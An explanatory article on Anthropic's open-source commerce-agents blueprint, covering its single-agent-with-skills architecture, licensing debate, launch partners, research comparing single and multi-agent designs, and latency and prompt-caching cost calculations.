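# Anthropic's Blueprint for Building Commerce Agents on Claude

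## What Anthropic released in September 2026

On 2 September 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, released a free kit for building commerce agents. A commerce agent is an AI system that helps people buy or sell from an online catalogue by answering questions and taking actions, such as putting goods in a cart. The kit contains a shopping agent, which serves customers inside a retailer's own app or website, and a merchant agent, which serves the people who run the store. Anthropic calls the kit a blueprint. A retailer copies the code, connects it to its own systems and owns the result.

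The main part of the release is a code repository, commerce-agents, available on GitHub under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026), a long engineering guide published the same day, explains the reasoning behind the code and covers the agents' architecture, speed, cost and testing. The release also includes a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Commerce agent*, the plugin has four commands. One generates a first version of an agent from developers' answers to questions about their systems, one adds a single function to an existing agent, one writes tests, and one compares a company's existing agent with Anthropic's reference version. The release also has eight live demonstrations on Anthropic's sales page, *Claude for commerce*, for people who want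 to see the agents at work before they write any code.

### From a message to a filled cart

A language model is a program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to continue whatever text it receives. It produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own, it can only produce text, so it can't see a store's stock or put anything in a cart. The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026) gives a workable lay definition of an agent as something that carries out tasks of several steps on a user's behalf, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The difference comes from the software around the model.

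In its launch announcement, Anthropic's *Building commerce agents with Claude*, the company imagines a customer who needs "a tent, sleeping bag, and stove for a weekend trip with two kids". No single product answers that. The message goes first to the harness, which is the ordinary program around the model that runs its requests, keeps records and enforces rules. (Programmers use the word loosely, and often interchangeably with "scaffold".) The harness assembles a request in three parts:

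1. The system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that the model receives with every request. In the shopping agent these include how to search for products, how the cart and checkout work, and a rule to state prices and availability only from the store's data.
2. A list of tools. A tool is a function the model can ask the harness to run, such as a catalogue search, and the list gives each one's name, purpose and required inputs.
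3. The conversation so far, which at this point is one sentence long.

The model can reply with a tool call instead of an answer to the customer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model never runs anything itself. It outputs a structured request that names a function and its inputs, the application's code runs the function, and the result goes back into the conversation. For the camping trip, the model might output three calls at once to a tool named search_products, one each for a family tent, sleeping bags and a camping stove. The harness passes them to the retailer's existing search engine, which returns three ranked lists. The harness then adds the lists to the conversation and sends the whole conversation to the model again, because the model keeps no memory from one request to the next.

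Now that the conversation includes real products, the model may generate a question for the customer about the number of adults, which determines the tent size, or the forecast, since cold weather affects the choice of sleeping bags. It may also load a skill, which is a set of instructions for one kind of task, added to the conversation only when needed. The blueprint includes a skill for planning a set of items around a goal and a budget, which suits this request. The model then calls a presentation tool with the IDs of the chosen products. The retailer's server looks up their records, and the customer sees product cards on the screen.

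Suppose the customer likes the second tent and wants four sleeping bags. The model calls the cart tool, and the harness checks the product numbers before it adds anything to the cart. In the last step, the checkout handoff, the agent passes the filled cart to the retailer's own checkout. The customer places the order there because the agent cannot take payment.

Engineers call this cycle of request, tool call, result and new request the agent loop. Shazal and Koen say it runs until the agent has reached the goal. Nobody writes the sequence of steps in advance, so the agent might start with a question one day and a search the next, even for the same camping request.

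### The two agents and their four industries

The shopping agent has five skills: search and discovery, research before a purchase, planning toward a goal, customer care, and memory. It compares shortlisted products, tells customers where an order is, explains how to return an item, and remembers what customers ask it to remember for later conversations.

The merchant agent runs a similar loop with different tools. A manager can ask what to discount to clear last season's stock, and the agent answers from the store's sales history. It can also explain why a sales figure moved, give a daily digest of low stock, slow sellers and problem orders, and draft listings, price changes, promotions and marketing campaigns. Anthropic intends it for independent sellers on a marketplace as well as a retailer's employees. The system stores everything the agent proposes as a staged change and applies it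 only after a person approves it.

Anthropic built a customer storefront and a merchant portal for each of four industries, all with fictional data. The retail example is the simplest. Hotel rooms are sold for particular dates, so the travel storefront handles dated inventory and itineraries, and the portal has an occupancy calendar. In the telecom example, some fees are regulated, so the server supplies the wording of fee disclosures and the merchant agent cannot change those fees. A proposed price change also shows how many phone lines it would affect. The entertainment example covers ticketing and adds temporary seat holds, waiting lists, ticket transfers and a venue map. The examples are starting points, and other kinds of business that sell from a catalogue can adapt the same pattern.

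A retailer can run either agent in three ways, which differ mainly in how much of the loop it operates itself.

| Way to run the agent | Who operates the loop | Where it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Messages API | The retailer's own code sends each request and handles each tool call | Claude API, Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry, or the retailer's own gateway |
| Claude Agent SDK | The retailer runs a ready-made loop, the same one that powers Claude Code | The same platforms |
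| Claude Managed Agents (beta) | Anthropic hosts the loop and its infrastructure | Claude API |

An API is an interface through which one program calls another, and an SDK is a package of code for developers. The last column shows that the hosted option works only on the Claude API. Anthropic's launch announcement lists the Claude API and the three big cloud platforms without mentioning this restriction. A retailer whose contracts tie it to Amazon's cloud can still use the blueprint, but it has to run the agent loop itself.

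The Italian IT firm noze points out in *Anthropic releases commerce-agents* that the repository defines each agent once, through its prompt, skills, tools and approval gates, and that all three options share this definition. This makes it easier to switch between them. (noze dates the release to 1 September, but Anthropic's guide gives 2 September.) The Claude model can also be changed. By default, the shopping agent uses Claude Sonnet 5 and the merchant agent uses the larger Claude Opus 5, according to a blog post by the software agency Tenten, *Anthropic Open-Sourced Claude Commerce Agents, but Merchants Still Own Checkout Risk*.

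### What "blueprint" means

Press accounts described the release differently. The Reuters article *Anthropic launches AI agent blueprints for retailers ahead of holiday shopping season* (McLymore, 2026) called the blueprints guidelines, though the repository also contains runnable programs. The trade publication Digital Commerce 360 wrote of new features for Claude, but the release added nothing to the model. The e-commerce developer Elogic found enough confusion among its readers to publish a list of corrections. The blueprint is not a store platform, a hosted service or a new Claude model, and shoppers do not encounter it in Anthropic's Claude app.

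Anthropic describes the blueprint as "an open reference implementation, not a supported product". A reference implementation is a working example that shows developers how to build something. The chipmaker Nvidia uses "blueprint" in the same sense for its *Retail Agentic Commerce*, a code example for AI-driven checkout that it last updated in March 2026.

Anthropic does not maintain the code, accept contributions to it, or offer a service level agreement, which is a contract promising a certain standard of availability or repair. A retailer starts by forking the repository, or making its own copy. If someone later finds a fault in the original, the retailer has to notice and fix its copy. The retailer's agreement with Anthropic or a cloud provider for the use of Claude is separate, and a guarantee that the model will respond does not cover the cart code.

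The copy is also deliberately incomplete. The business software company commercetools explains in *Build a shopping agent with the Anthropic commerce-agents blueprint* that the blueprint supplies the loop, the tools and the guardrails, while the retailer supplies the backend, which connects them to a real catalogue and cart. Anthropic also leaves business rules, authorisation and legal compliance to the retailer, according to the repository's documentation, quoted by noze. The announcement's promise of an agent running "in days" should be read with the retailer's share of the work in mind.

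Anthropic also has its own shopping agent, Claude Duet, which it released in preview on 21 October 2026. Duet works in the background across a user's connected apps and, as The Straits Times reported, can buy things online with the user's approval. It works for an individual, while an agent built from the blueprint works inside one retailer's store.

### Is it open source?

Within a day of the release, some readers objected to calling it open source. *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 智东西, puts "open source" in quotation marks and takes up a commenter's complaint that the release is sample code that needs Claude's paid API, and so is not strictly open source. The article adds that the design works only through Claude Code or Claude Managed Agents. This overstates the restriction, because the Messages API route requires neither. But every route Anthropic provides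 uses a Claude model, which Anthropic charges for.

The Apache 2.0 licence covers the code, not the model. It lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the code, provided they keep the required notices. It does not oblige Anthropic to accept other people's improvements or anyone to supply a free model. Jiang (2026), writing in *Claude for Commerce* for a company that sells customer-service agents, says the repository is free, but the retailer pays for its use of Claude and for the work of connecting its systems.

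Other companies soon published their own versions, as the licence allows. Two weeks after the release, *Running the Claude Commerce Agent on WooCommerce* (Banerjee, 2026) presented a version from WooCommerce, which makes widely used software for online stores. That version is in WooCommerce's own public repository and still requires an Anthropic API key, the credential through which Anthropic bills an account. Shopware, another maker of store software, also published a version. According to Elogic, Shopware put its additions under the MIT licence, which is also permissive, and left Anthropic's portion under Apache 2.0.

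The licence does not forbid a retailer from replacing Claude with another company's model, but the switch would take work. Anthropic wrote the code for Claude's interface, and two of the three ways to run it rely on Anthropic's own agent software. Shazal and Koen warn that a prompt tuned for one model may do worse on another. They are referring to changes between Claude models, but switching to another company's model would presumably take at least as much rewriting.

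"Open source" is therefore the right term for the code, but the commenter's point about dependence still holds. A retailer that builds on the code without switching to another model pays for Claude in every conversation, which is probably why Anthropic can afford to give the code away.

### The companies at the launch

The announcement includes statements of support from eleven companies, which Jiang lists as Shopify, Wix, Square, Visa, Mastercard, Klaviyo, Intuit, Priceline, Zomato, Fetch and Accenture. Elogic puts all eleven under the heading "Who already runs it", but their statements do not support that. The statements describe quite different relationships to the blueprint, and some do not mention it.

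Anthropic names Shopify and Priceline as customers that already have agents on Claude. Priceline, a travel-booking company, says it built the latest generation of its assistant, Penny, on Claude. It does not say that Penny uses the blueprint's code, so this is evidence about the model rather than the blueprint. Shopify, whose software runs online stores for other businesses, was also building on the blueprint, with example code that connects the agents to a merchant's Shopify store.

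Wix, Zomato and Fetch had tried the code. Engineers at Wix, which makes website-building software, had an agent taking prompts within fifteen minutes. Zomato, a food-delivery company, said it had no trouble with setup and recognised practices from building its own agent. Fetch, a shopping-rewards company, had both agents running locally in under an hour. A team there also ran the Claude Code workflow twice and got two different architectures, which its product manager praised because each matched what the team had asked for. These reports cover only installation and first trials, so they provide little evidence of how an agent behaves with thousands of customers.

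Digital Commerce 360 reported that the consultancy Accenture and the payment networks Visa and Mastercard would use the designs in what they offer clients and merchants. Accenture describes taking clients from concept to production, while Visa and Mastercard describe adding trusted payments to agents that merchants build. None of the three gives an example of a store where this has happened.

The remaining three companies, Square (payments), Klaviyo (marketing) and Intuit (accounting), supply software to businesses. Their statements are about their work with Claude or Anthropic in general and do not mention the blueprint.

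None of the eleven reported serving customers with an agent built from the published code, which is unsurprising on launch day, so the sales gains in the announcement come from earlier agents on Claude. By 5 September, Tenten counted 1,921 stars, which are GitHub's bookmarks, and 318 forks, which are copies of the repository. Making a fork takes one click, however, and the count does not distinguish retailers' engineering teams from curious students.

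## One agent with skills instead of many specialised agents

In the blueprint, one agent runs the whole conversation, and skills hold the know-how that differs between a retailer's departments. The same agent can find a tent, fill a cart and later explain how to return a sleeping bag, work that most retailers split between departments. Shazal and Koen advise against copying that split with one specialised agent per department and an orchestrator, meaning a main agent that passes each task to the right specialist. The blueprint also has no separate program that sorts messages by topic before they reach the agent.

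### The loop and four places for know-how

Every task uses the same loop as the camping example. The harness sends the model its context, which is all the text the model works from. It then runs any tool calls in the output, several at once if they don't depend on each other, and sends the conversation back with the results added. Each pass is called a model turn. The loop ends when the output contains no tool calls, by which point the model has usually answered the customer or asked them a question.

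Every retailer uses the same model, so a retailer shapes its agent by choosing what goes in the context and what the tools can do. The retailer can put its know-how in four places.

| Place | What it holds | When it enters the context | Example from the blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions | With every request | State prices only from the store's data |
| Skill | Instructions for one kind of task | When the model loads it; it then stays in the conversation | Customer care |
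| Tool | Program code, plus a short definition for the model | The definition with every request, the result after each call | Catalogue search |
| Subagent | A second model session with its own context | Only its answer comes back | Sales analysis for the merchant agent |

A skill starts with a text file. The context always includes a short description of each skill, and the model calls a tool to read the full text when a task requires it, according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*. The file can refer to other files. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* gives the example of a PDF skill that keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, which the model opens only when it needs to fill in a form. When a customer asks the shopping agent about a late parcel, the model can load the customer care skill without loading the other four.

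A skill and a subagent can contain the same instructions, but those instructions go into different sessions. A returns skill adds the returns procedure to a session that already includes the whole conversation, whereas a returns subagent starts with the procedure and whatever the main agent has passed on. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic describes a subagent as working independently and returning results.

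### What goes in the system prompt

Loading a skill takes an extra model turn, during which the customer waits. Text in the system prompt needs no extra turn, but the model processes it in every request, even when it is irrelevant, and rarely used instructions compete with the useful ones for the model's attention. Shazal and Koen therefore put anything that a third or more of the traffic needs in the system prompt, and the rest in skills.

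Anthropic offers the one-third figure as a starting point and does not explain how it was derived. A retailer should adjust it based on its own traffic and its evals, which are repeatable tests of what the agent does in a given situation. A fashion retailer where four in ten conversations are about returns would move its returns rules into the prompt, while a furniture shop with few returns would leave them in a skill.

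Safety and legal rules, brand constraints, and key facts about the customer, such as allergies, go in the prompt even if they rarely matter. This is presumably because a skill takes effect only if the model loads it, and missing an allergy is much worse than making the prompt slightly longer. The harness can also avoid the extra turn when it can predict which skill the model will need. For example, if a customer opens the chat from an order-tracking page, the harness can add the customer care skill before the first request.

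The shopping agent's prompt covers product search, the cart and checkout, how to present results, and the rule about stating only what the store's data supports. Its five skills, from search and discovery to memory, cover the rest. Search appears in both the prompt and the skills because nearly every session needs the basic rules, while the skill is presumably for harder searches. The merchant agent's five skills are performance-insights, catalog-listings, inventory-operations, pricing-promotions and marketing-campaigns.

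Five skills are few enough for a model to choose between reliably. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) tested how often OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini picked the right skill from lists of 5 to 200. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to about 20 skills and fell to roughly 20% at 200. Similarity between skills also mattered. With 20 clearly distinct skills the models made no errors, but accuracy dropped by 18 to 30% when the 20 skills were pairs of near-duplicates. Both models are old by now, so the thresholds have probably moved, but the finding about similarity is still useful to a retailer that adds its own skills. In the blueprint, the closest pair may be pricing-promotions and marketing-campaigns, since a request to "run a sale on winter coats" could belong to either.

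The placement rule will also become outdated. Shazal and Koen expect the limits behind it to loosen as models get better at handling long contexts and many tools. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company has already removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models.

### Tools that call the retailer's own systems

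A retailer already has a search engine, a cart, a stock system and rules for promotions, which its staff have tuned over years with data that the model never receives. Shazal and Koen want the agent's tools to call these systems rather than rebuild them. When the model calls search_products, the results should arrive already ranked. The model then picks the results that suit the customer's goal and chooses how many to show and in what form. In the commercetools tutorial, developers connect the blueprint to their existing catalogue in a live system, then check that a chat message creates a real cart in that system.

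The drawback is that faults in the store's search engine also affect the agent. If a search for "tent for four" misses the family tents, the model can try other words, but it cannot recommend a product that the engine never returns.

Developers often put too much logic into a tool. For example, a tool that checks availability might get the product number from the catalogue, each branch's inventory from the stock system and cut-off times from the delivery system, then apply the rules on substitutes and store pickup in its own code. Whenever the rules change, someone has to remember to update the tool. Shazal and Koen would move this logic into the retailer's backend, behind a single function that the tool calls to check availability.

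Tool results become part of the context, so a tool should return only the information the model needs to make a choice. The most common waste is including image URLs in every search result. Error messages should contain an instruction, such as "include a product ID when asking about availability", because the model can't tell from a bare error code what to correct.

### Why a product card is a tool call

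Most of a commerce agent's replies are product cards, comparison tables, itineraries or seat maps rather than prose, so the model has to produce structured data that the app can draw. Some teams start by prompting the model to put special tags around product names, which the app converts into cards. Shazal and Koen found that this breaks down as the number of screen elements grows. Models are trained less on a retailer's invented tags than on tool calls, so they make more mistakes with the tags, especially when one element sits inside another. Every new element also lengthens the prompt, and every edit to the prompt can affect other parts of it. Old conversations end up in a format that only the retailer's own software can read.

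The blueprint makes each screen element a tool. For example, the model calls present_products to show three tents and present_plan_comparison to compare phone plans. The server validates the call and fills in the product records, and the app draws the result. One drawback is that the cards appear in steps, because the server waits for each main part of the call before passing it on.

The presentation calls also help the model identify the right product when a customer looks at the screen and asks for "the third one". The model can't see the screen, but its last presentation call is still in the conversation and lists the products in order. This works only if the list matches what the customer sees. If the app sorts the cards by price after the call, or rearranges two columns into one on a phone, the third entry may be a different product. Shazal and Koen therefore tell developers to give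 the call the same rows and order as the screen.

### The argument against one agent per department

A customer's later message may depend on many things, including the layout of the screen, the contents of the cart, the budget they mentioned ten minutes ago and the products they have already rejected. The first premise of the argument against department agents is that all of this context applies across topics in a shopping conversation. A customer moves from choosing a tent to asking about delivery and back again, and expects to be understood throughout.

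The second premise is that every handoff loses some of it. (A handoff between agents has nothing to do with the checkout handoff.) The orchestrator holds the full conversation and writes a message for the subagent, which works from that message. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, put the point formally. Let C be the full context, M the message written from it, and Y the correct answer. Then

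I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof is short. Suppose some method gives good answers from M. An agent with C could write the same message for itself and apply the same method, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher. A subagent may of course fetch new facts with its tools, but the main agent could call those tools too.

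The inequality concerns the best possible use of C, which real models do not achieve because they miss relevant facts in long or cluttered contexts. Tran and Kiela represent this as a degraded version of C, which is not guaranteed to be better than a well-written M. So the second premise is strongest when the model handles long contexts well, and twenty rounds of search results could weaken it.

Shazal and Koen's third premise is that a handoff can use several times as many tokens and adds seconds of waiting. The orchestrator has to write the message, the subagent has to process its own instructions, and the orchestrator has to process the reply before the customer gets an answer.

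The fourth premise is that the work does not divide cleanly between departments. Suppose a customer writes, "The boots I ordered last month are too small. Do you have the next size up, and will the socks in my cart still fit?" The agent needs the order history to identify the boots, their size and the purchase date. It also needs the catalogue to find the next size and the cart to check the socks. A single agent can load the customer care skill and look up the order, the returns policy and the cart in one turn. It then uses the order to look up the larger boots, explains how to return the old pair, and offers to add the new pair to the cart.

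A returns subagent would need access to all three systems. If the retailer grants it, and does the same for the other departments, each subagent ends up with access to nearly everything, and separating them achieves little. If the retailer refuses, the returns subagent has to stop halfway and pass the job to a catalogue subagent. If the customer said at the start that she has wide feet, but the message to the catalogue subagent mentions only her size, that subagent may well suggest a narrow pair.

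Developers could avoid the loss by passing on the entire conversation every time, but each subagent would then have to process the full history as well as its own instructions, making it much like a skill but more expensive. Skills also keep each department's instructions in a separate file, which was the appeal of department agents. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* describes the same change for agents in general, from an expectation of separate agents for coding, research, finance and marketing to one general agent with skills.

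### When a second agent is worth having

Shazal and Koen make two exceptions. One is a self-contained task that produces a lot of material but a short answer. A research subagent may read dozens of documents, write and run code, and follow several false leads, but the main agent needs only the conclusion, so a separate context is an advantage. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, a software developer's account, describes what happened without this separation. The raw transcript of a subagent's work stayed in the main agent's context for every later turn, whether or not it was still useful.

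The blueprint has one subagent of this kind. The merchant agent can pass a question about sales to an optional analysis subagent, which Anthropic limits to reading data, with caps on time and size. If a manager asks why revenue fell in March, the subagent can run a long series of database queries and return a few lines. The handoff loses little because the question makes sense without further context. Anthropic has used far more agents on work that is easy to divide. In November 2026 it reported that 1,000 agents running on a preliminary version of its Fable 5.2 model had worked together to reproduce a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

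The other exception is a regulated business, such as a pharmacy or a financial service, that already has its own agent and compliance rules. The shopping agent should transfer the customer to that agent, which then talks to the customer directly until the task is done. Otherwise the shopping agent would have to paraphrase both the customer's questions and the other agent's answers, which could be dangerous when they concern medicines.

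### Amazon, Walmart and Nvidia

Amazon's shopping assistant, called Rufus until 13 May 2026 and Alexa for Shopping since then, looks like a counterexample because it divides work between models. Amazon says a router uses different models for different types of query, including Claude Sonnet, Amazon's own Nova and a custom model built on its store data, to balance ability, speed and answer quality. Dividing work between models is different from dividing it between departments, since several models could in principle receive the same instructions and conversation. Whether the objection about lost context applies depends on how much of the conversation each model receives, which Amazon does not explain.

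Walmart announced four "super agents" in July 2025, for shoppers, employees, suppliers and software developers. Each is meant to be the single entry point for its group and to call on narrower agents behind it. The blueprint also divides agents by user, with one for customers and another for staff, but Walmart's narrower agents are closer to the design that Anthropic advises against. Nvidia's *Retail Agentic Commerce* also has separate agents for jobs such as promotions, recommendations and messages after a purchase. Some of these jobs would qualify under the exception for self-contained tasks, since writing a delivery message, for example, needs little information beyond the order.

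None of this is strong evidence either way. A large company may divide its agents because different teams build them, or because the agents existed before it had an overall plan. Only a comparison on the same tasks can show whether the division helps.

### Tests of one agent against several

Shazal and Koen say that Anthropic compared these designs across several enterprise deployments, and that a single agent with skills consistently gave better results than either subagents or one prompt containing every instruction. It was often cheaper and faster too. They publish no figures, name no deployments, and do not say how much effort went into tuning the alternatives. Anthropic also has a stake in skills, a format it introduced, although the advice would reduce the number of tokens it sells per conversation.

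The closest independent test is *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026). It compared a single agent with a team of three agents built from the same model, on a benchmark of customer-service conversations in which another model plays the customer. The team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, a database agent that made all the tool calls, and an adviser on store policy. Each system attempted 50 retail tasks three times.

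| Model | Single agent: tasks passed | Team of three: tasks passed | Tokens the team wrote, relative to the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 68.0% | 44.7% | 3.1 times |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.0% | 48.0% | 4.9 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.3% | 41.3% | 5.2 times |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 25.3% | 5.1 times |

The team's losses are large, but a token limit on the team explains part of them. The limit was four times what the single agent used in a fairly long conversation, and between 16% and 67% of the team's retail conversations ended because they reached it. Yang and Shi removed the limit for three pairings of model and industry, none of them in retail. The team then matched the single agent in two pairings and still did worse in the third.

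The team was also flawed because its orchestrator never received the tool definitions. The orchestrator often ordered actions with the wrong names or inputs, and the database agent carried out only a quarter of its data-change orders exactly as written. A fix raised that share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full test. A retailer's engineers would probably notice and correct such a fault.

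In a further experiment, Yang and Shi had one agent follow the team's routine of planning and reviewing each action, in a single context and under the same token limit. On telecom tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, it passed 36%, compared with 12% for the team and 34% for the plain single agent. The extra planning therefore did not cause the team's lower score there. The cause was either splitting the work or hiding the tool definitions from the planner, which was itself a result of the split. The policy adviser also did not measurably reduce wrong changes to the database, though preventing them was its main purpose.

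This supports the premises about lost context and cost. It doesn't directly test the blueprint, because the team was divided into planning, data and policy roles rather than departments, and the single agent had no skills to load. The simulated customers were also probably more cooperative than real ones.

How widely the result applies depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations. Relative to a single agent, team performance ranged from 80.8% better on financial analysis to 70% worse on a planning task in which each step depended on the one before. Teams also did badly on work that needed many tools, and tended to do worse than a single agent when it could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. None of these tests involved a customer, but a shopping conversation also needs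 many tools and each step depends on earlier ones, while an analysis of last quarter's sales looks more like the financial task. The blueprint uses a subagent for sales analysis and little else, which fits this pattern.

Some of the reported advantage of teams may come from using more computation. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and five kinds of team the same allowance of reasoning tokens for questions that require several facts. The single agent came first or tied at every allowance except the smallest, which was too small for useful reasoning. Li started with teams of three or four agents and rewrote each agent as a skill for a single agent. Token use fell by 54% on average and response time by 50%, while accuracy changed by between −2 and +4 percentage points. The tasks were mathematics, programming and factual questions, and the programming test checked only whether the code had valid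 syntax. Li's agent used all its skills within one request, whereas loading each skill takes a turn in the blueprint, so the blueprint's savings would be smaller.

The best evidence for using several agents comes from Fu-Hinthorn (2025), *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures*. He ran 100 retail service tasks on GPT-4o and kept adding unrelated domains, such as car repair and restaurant booking, each with 19 tools and a page of instructions. With one extra domain, the single agent did slightly better than the teams of agents. With two or more, its score fell sharply, and its token use kept growing while the teams' token use stayed flat. Fu-Hinthorn works for LangChain, which sells software for building agents and publishes the team designs he tested, but he also reports their weaknesses. Most errors in the orchestrator design came from the orchestrator paraphrasing its subagents, and the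 design improved considerably once it could forward their answers word for word.

The single agent in that test had every instruction in one prompt, a design that Shazal and Koen also reject. Skills would have kept the car repair instructions out of a conversation about shoes, but the car repair tools would have remained because the blueprint sends its tool definitions with every request. A retailer that keeps adding services could therefore see the same decline. Anthropic recommends revealing both tools and instructions only as the agent needs them, in an article of 22 October 2026 on folding subagents into the main loop.

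## Response time and running cost

Each turn of the agent loop adds to the customer's wait and the retailer's bill. Shazal and Koen advise retailers to reduce both through engineering before considering a weaker model.

### How long a task takes

Task completion latency is the total time the agent needs to finish a task. Each model turn adds the time until the model has output its last token, plus the time its tools take to run. For a task of n turns,

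T = (g₁ + t₁) + (g₂ + t₂) + … + (gₙ + tₙ),

where g is generation time and t is tool time. Suppose the model takes 1.5 seconds to output a search call, the search engine takes 0.5 seconds, and the model then takes 5 seconds to output a reply showing three tents. The customer waits 7 seconds in all, and a search engine twice as fast would save only a quarter of a second.

A retailer can shorten T with fewer turns, faster tools or faster tokens. Cutting turns can save the most, because each one removes a whole bracket from the sum. If a customer opens the chat from a product page, the harness can put that page's data in the first request so the model can answer without a search. The system prompt can also tell the model to make independent calls together. The camping request then needs one turn for its three searches instead of three, and the customer waits only for the slowest search. A more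 capable model often plans its calls better too. Shazal and Koen say that once tasks take more than about five turns, the smarter model is frequently faster overall, even though it produces each token more slowly.

Tools get faster mainly when the retailer improves the systems behind them, but the harness can also start them earlier. The model outputs its calls one after another, so the first is complete before the second. Shazal and Koen have seen gaps of several seconds shrink to a few hundred milliseconds when the harness runs each call as soon as it is complete, which the Claude Agent SDK does by default. Running calls this way works best if the model is prompted to output the slowest call first.

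A retailer can get faster tokens by picking a smaller model or lowering the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons. It can also pay for Claude Opus 5.5's fast mode, which produces tokens up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*. Anthropic doesn't offer fast mode for the Sonnet models, so it is more relevant to the merchant agent than the shopping agent.

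Speeding up one part of the sum can slow down another, and gains in one part carry over only partly to the total. *Anthropic releases Claude Haiku 5.5 small model* (Riley, 2026) reports a test by Asana, which makes work-management software. With Haiku 5.5, the model ran up to 2.5 times faster on each turn of Asana's agent, while tasks finished a little over 30% sooner. If T were all generation time and the number of turns stayed the same, a 2.5-fold speedup would cut T by 60%. Tool time or extra turns may explain the difference, although 2.5 was also the best case, not the average.

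### What the customer sees while waiting

Perceived latency is the time until something happens on the screen. A reply with product cards typically takes 500 to 700 tokens, so an app that waits for the complete reply shows a spinner for five seconds or more. There are two ways to shorten this wait without changing the model.

Streaming shows the first part of a reply while the model is still generating the rest. Product cards arrive in steps by default. Developers can switch to a smoother stream, but they lose the guarantee of well-formed data, so the harness has to retry the occasional malformed call.

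The other is a progress line such as "finding hotels near the water". The harness can build this line from the search query the model has already produced, or developers can add a field to the tool where the model writes the line itself, which uses a few more tokens.

Shazal and Koen argue that relevant answers and completed tasks matter more than small gains in speed. In the deployments they have seen, quality did more for retention, engagement and cart size. They give no figures, and Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it charges more for its more capable models. The claim also covers only small gains, and elsewhere in the guide they warn that friction in a consumer app affects checkout rates and revenue. Asana's test doesn't resolve the question because it measured speed, not whether people got more done. A retailer could test the effect of speed by adding a second of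 delay to a random sample of conversations and comparing orders with the rest. The answers would be equally good in both groups, so any difference would come from the delay.

### Prompt caching

Each request in a conversation repeats almost everything in the one before. Prompt caching lets Anthropic's servers reuse their earlier work on the opening part of a request, called the prefix, without affecting the model's output. Shazal and Koen put the cost of reading a token from the cache at 0.1 times the normal input price, and the cost of writing one to it at about 1.25 times. They also found that the servers handle cached tokens 1.5 to 2 times faster when a request has around 100,000 of them.

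According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a developer marks a breakpoint in the request, and the server stores the processed prefix under a hash, a fingerprint computed from everything up to that point. A later request can reuse the stored prefix only if its own prefix produces the same hash, so changing even one character before the breakpoint prevents a match. The stored prefix lasts five minutes, and each use renews it at no charge.

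Everything after the first difference has to be processed afresh, so Shazal and Koen order a request by how often its parts change:

1. Global: the tool definitions and most of the system prompt, which are identical for every customer.
2. Session: the customer's details and the conversation so far, including any skills, which arrive as tool results.
3. Volatile: anything that changes during a conversation, such as the current time or the page the customer is viewing.

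According to Anthropic's Blueprint for Building Commerce Agents on Claude, the most common mistake is putting a timestamp at the top of the system prompt. If one request begins with "The time is 14:02:07" and the next with "The time is 14:02:31", the server can't reuse the thousands of identical tokens that follow. No error appears, but the retailer pays full price or more for every request. The remedy is to put the time in the newest customer message. If the harness replaces the old time on each request, the cache breakpoint also has to come before it.

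Tool definitions come before the system prompt, so changing one invalidates the whole cache. This is awkward for a retailer that wants to add tools only as the agent needs them. On some models, a beta feature lets developers add a tool partway through a conversation and keep the cached prefix.

A five-minute cache lifetime is enough for a busy store, where requests from other customers keep the global part in the cache. In a small shop with one conversation every twenty minutes, the global part would expire before each new conversation. Other retailers' traffic wouldn't help, because organisations never share caches. The shop could pay for a one-hour cache entry, which costs twice the normal input price to write.

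The savings are easy to calculate. If processing a prefix normally costs 1 unit, using it twice costs 1.25 + 0.1 = 1.35 units with caching and 2 without. More generally, let h be the hit rate, meaning the share of input tokens that come from the cache, and suppose the server writes all the others to it. The input then costs

0.1h + 1.25(1 − h)

of the uncached price. That is 0.215 at a hit rate of 90% and about 0.11 at 99%, which is the range Shazal and Koen report for the best deployments. Going from 90% to 99% therefore almost halves the input bill. Below about 22%, caching costs more than it saves.

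The guide's figure of 0.1 for cache reads is out of date for the newest models. Opus 5.5 launched with cache reads at 0.05 of the input price, and Anthropic halved the Sonnet 5.5 rate to match on 7 October 2026. With 0.05 in the formula, the input costs 0.17 of the uncached price at a 90% cache hit rate and 0.06 at 99%.

### The price of one conversation

The following estimate is for a camping conversation of eight model turns. It assumes that:

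- the system prompt and tool definitions come to 10,000 tokens, which other customers' conversations have already put in the cache;
- each turn adds 1,500 tokens of messages, tool results and earlier output;
- the model outputs 3,000 tokens in total, made up of four replies of 600 tokens and four shorter turns of 150.

Over the eight requests, the harness sends 134,000 input tokens. The server reads 122,000 of them from the cache, a hit rate of 91%, and writes the other 12,000 to it. At Anthropic's list prices for Sonnet 5.5, the reads cost 1.2 cents, the writes 3 cents and the output 3 cents.

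| Model | With caching | Without caching |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0.4 cents | 1.5 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 7.2 cents | 29.8 cents |
| Sonnet 5 | 8.4 cents | 29.8 cents |
| Opus 5.5 | 14.4 cents | 59.6 cents |
| Opus 5 | 21.1 cents | 74.5 cents |

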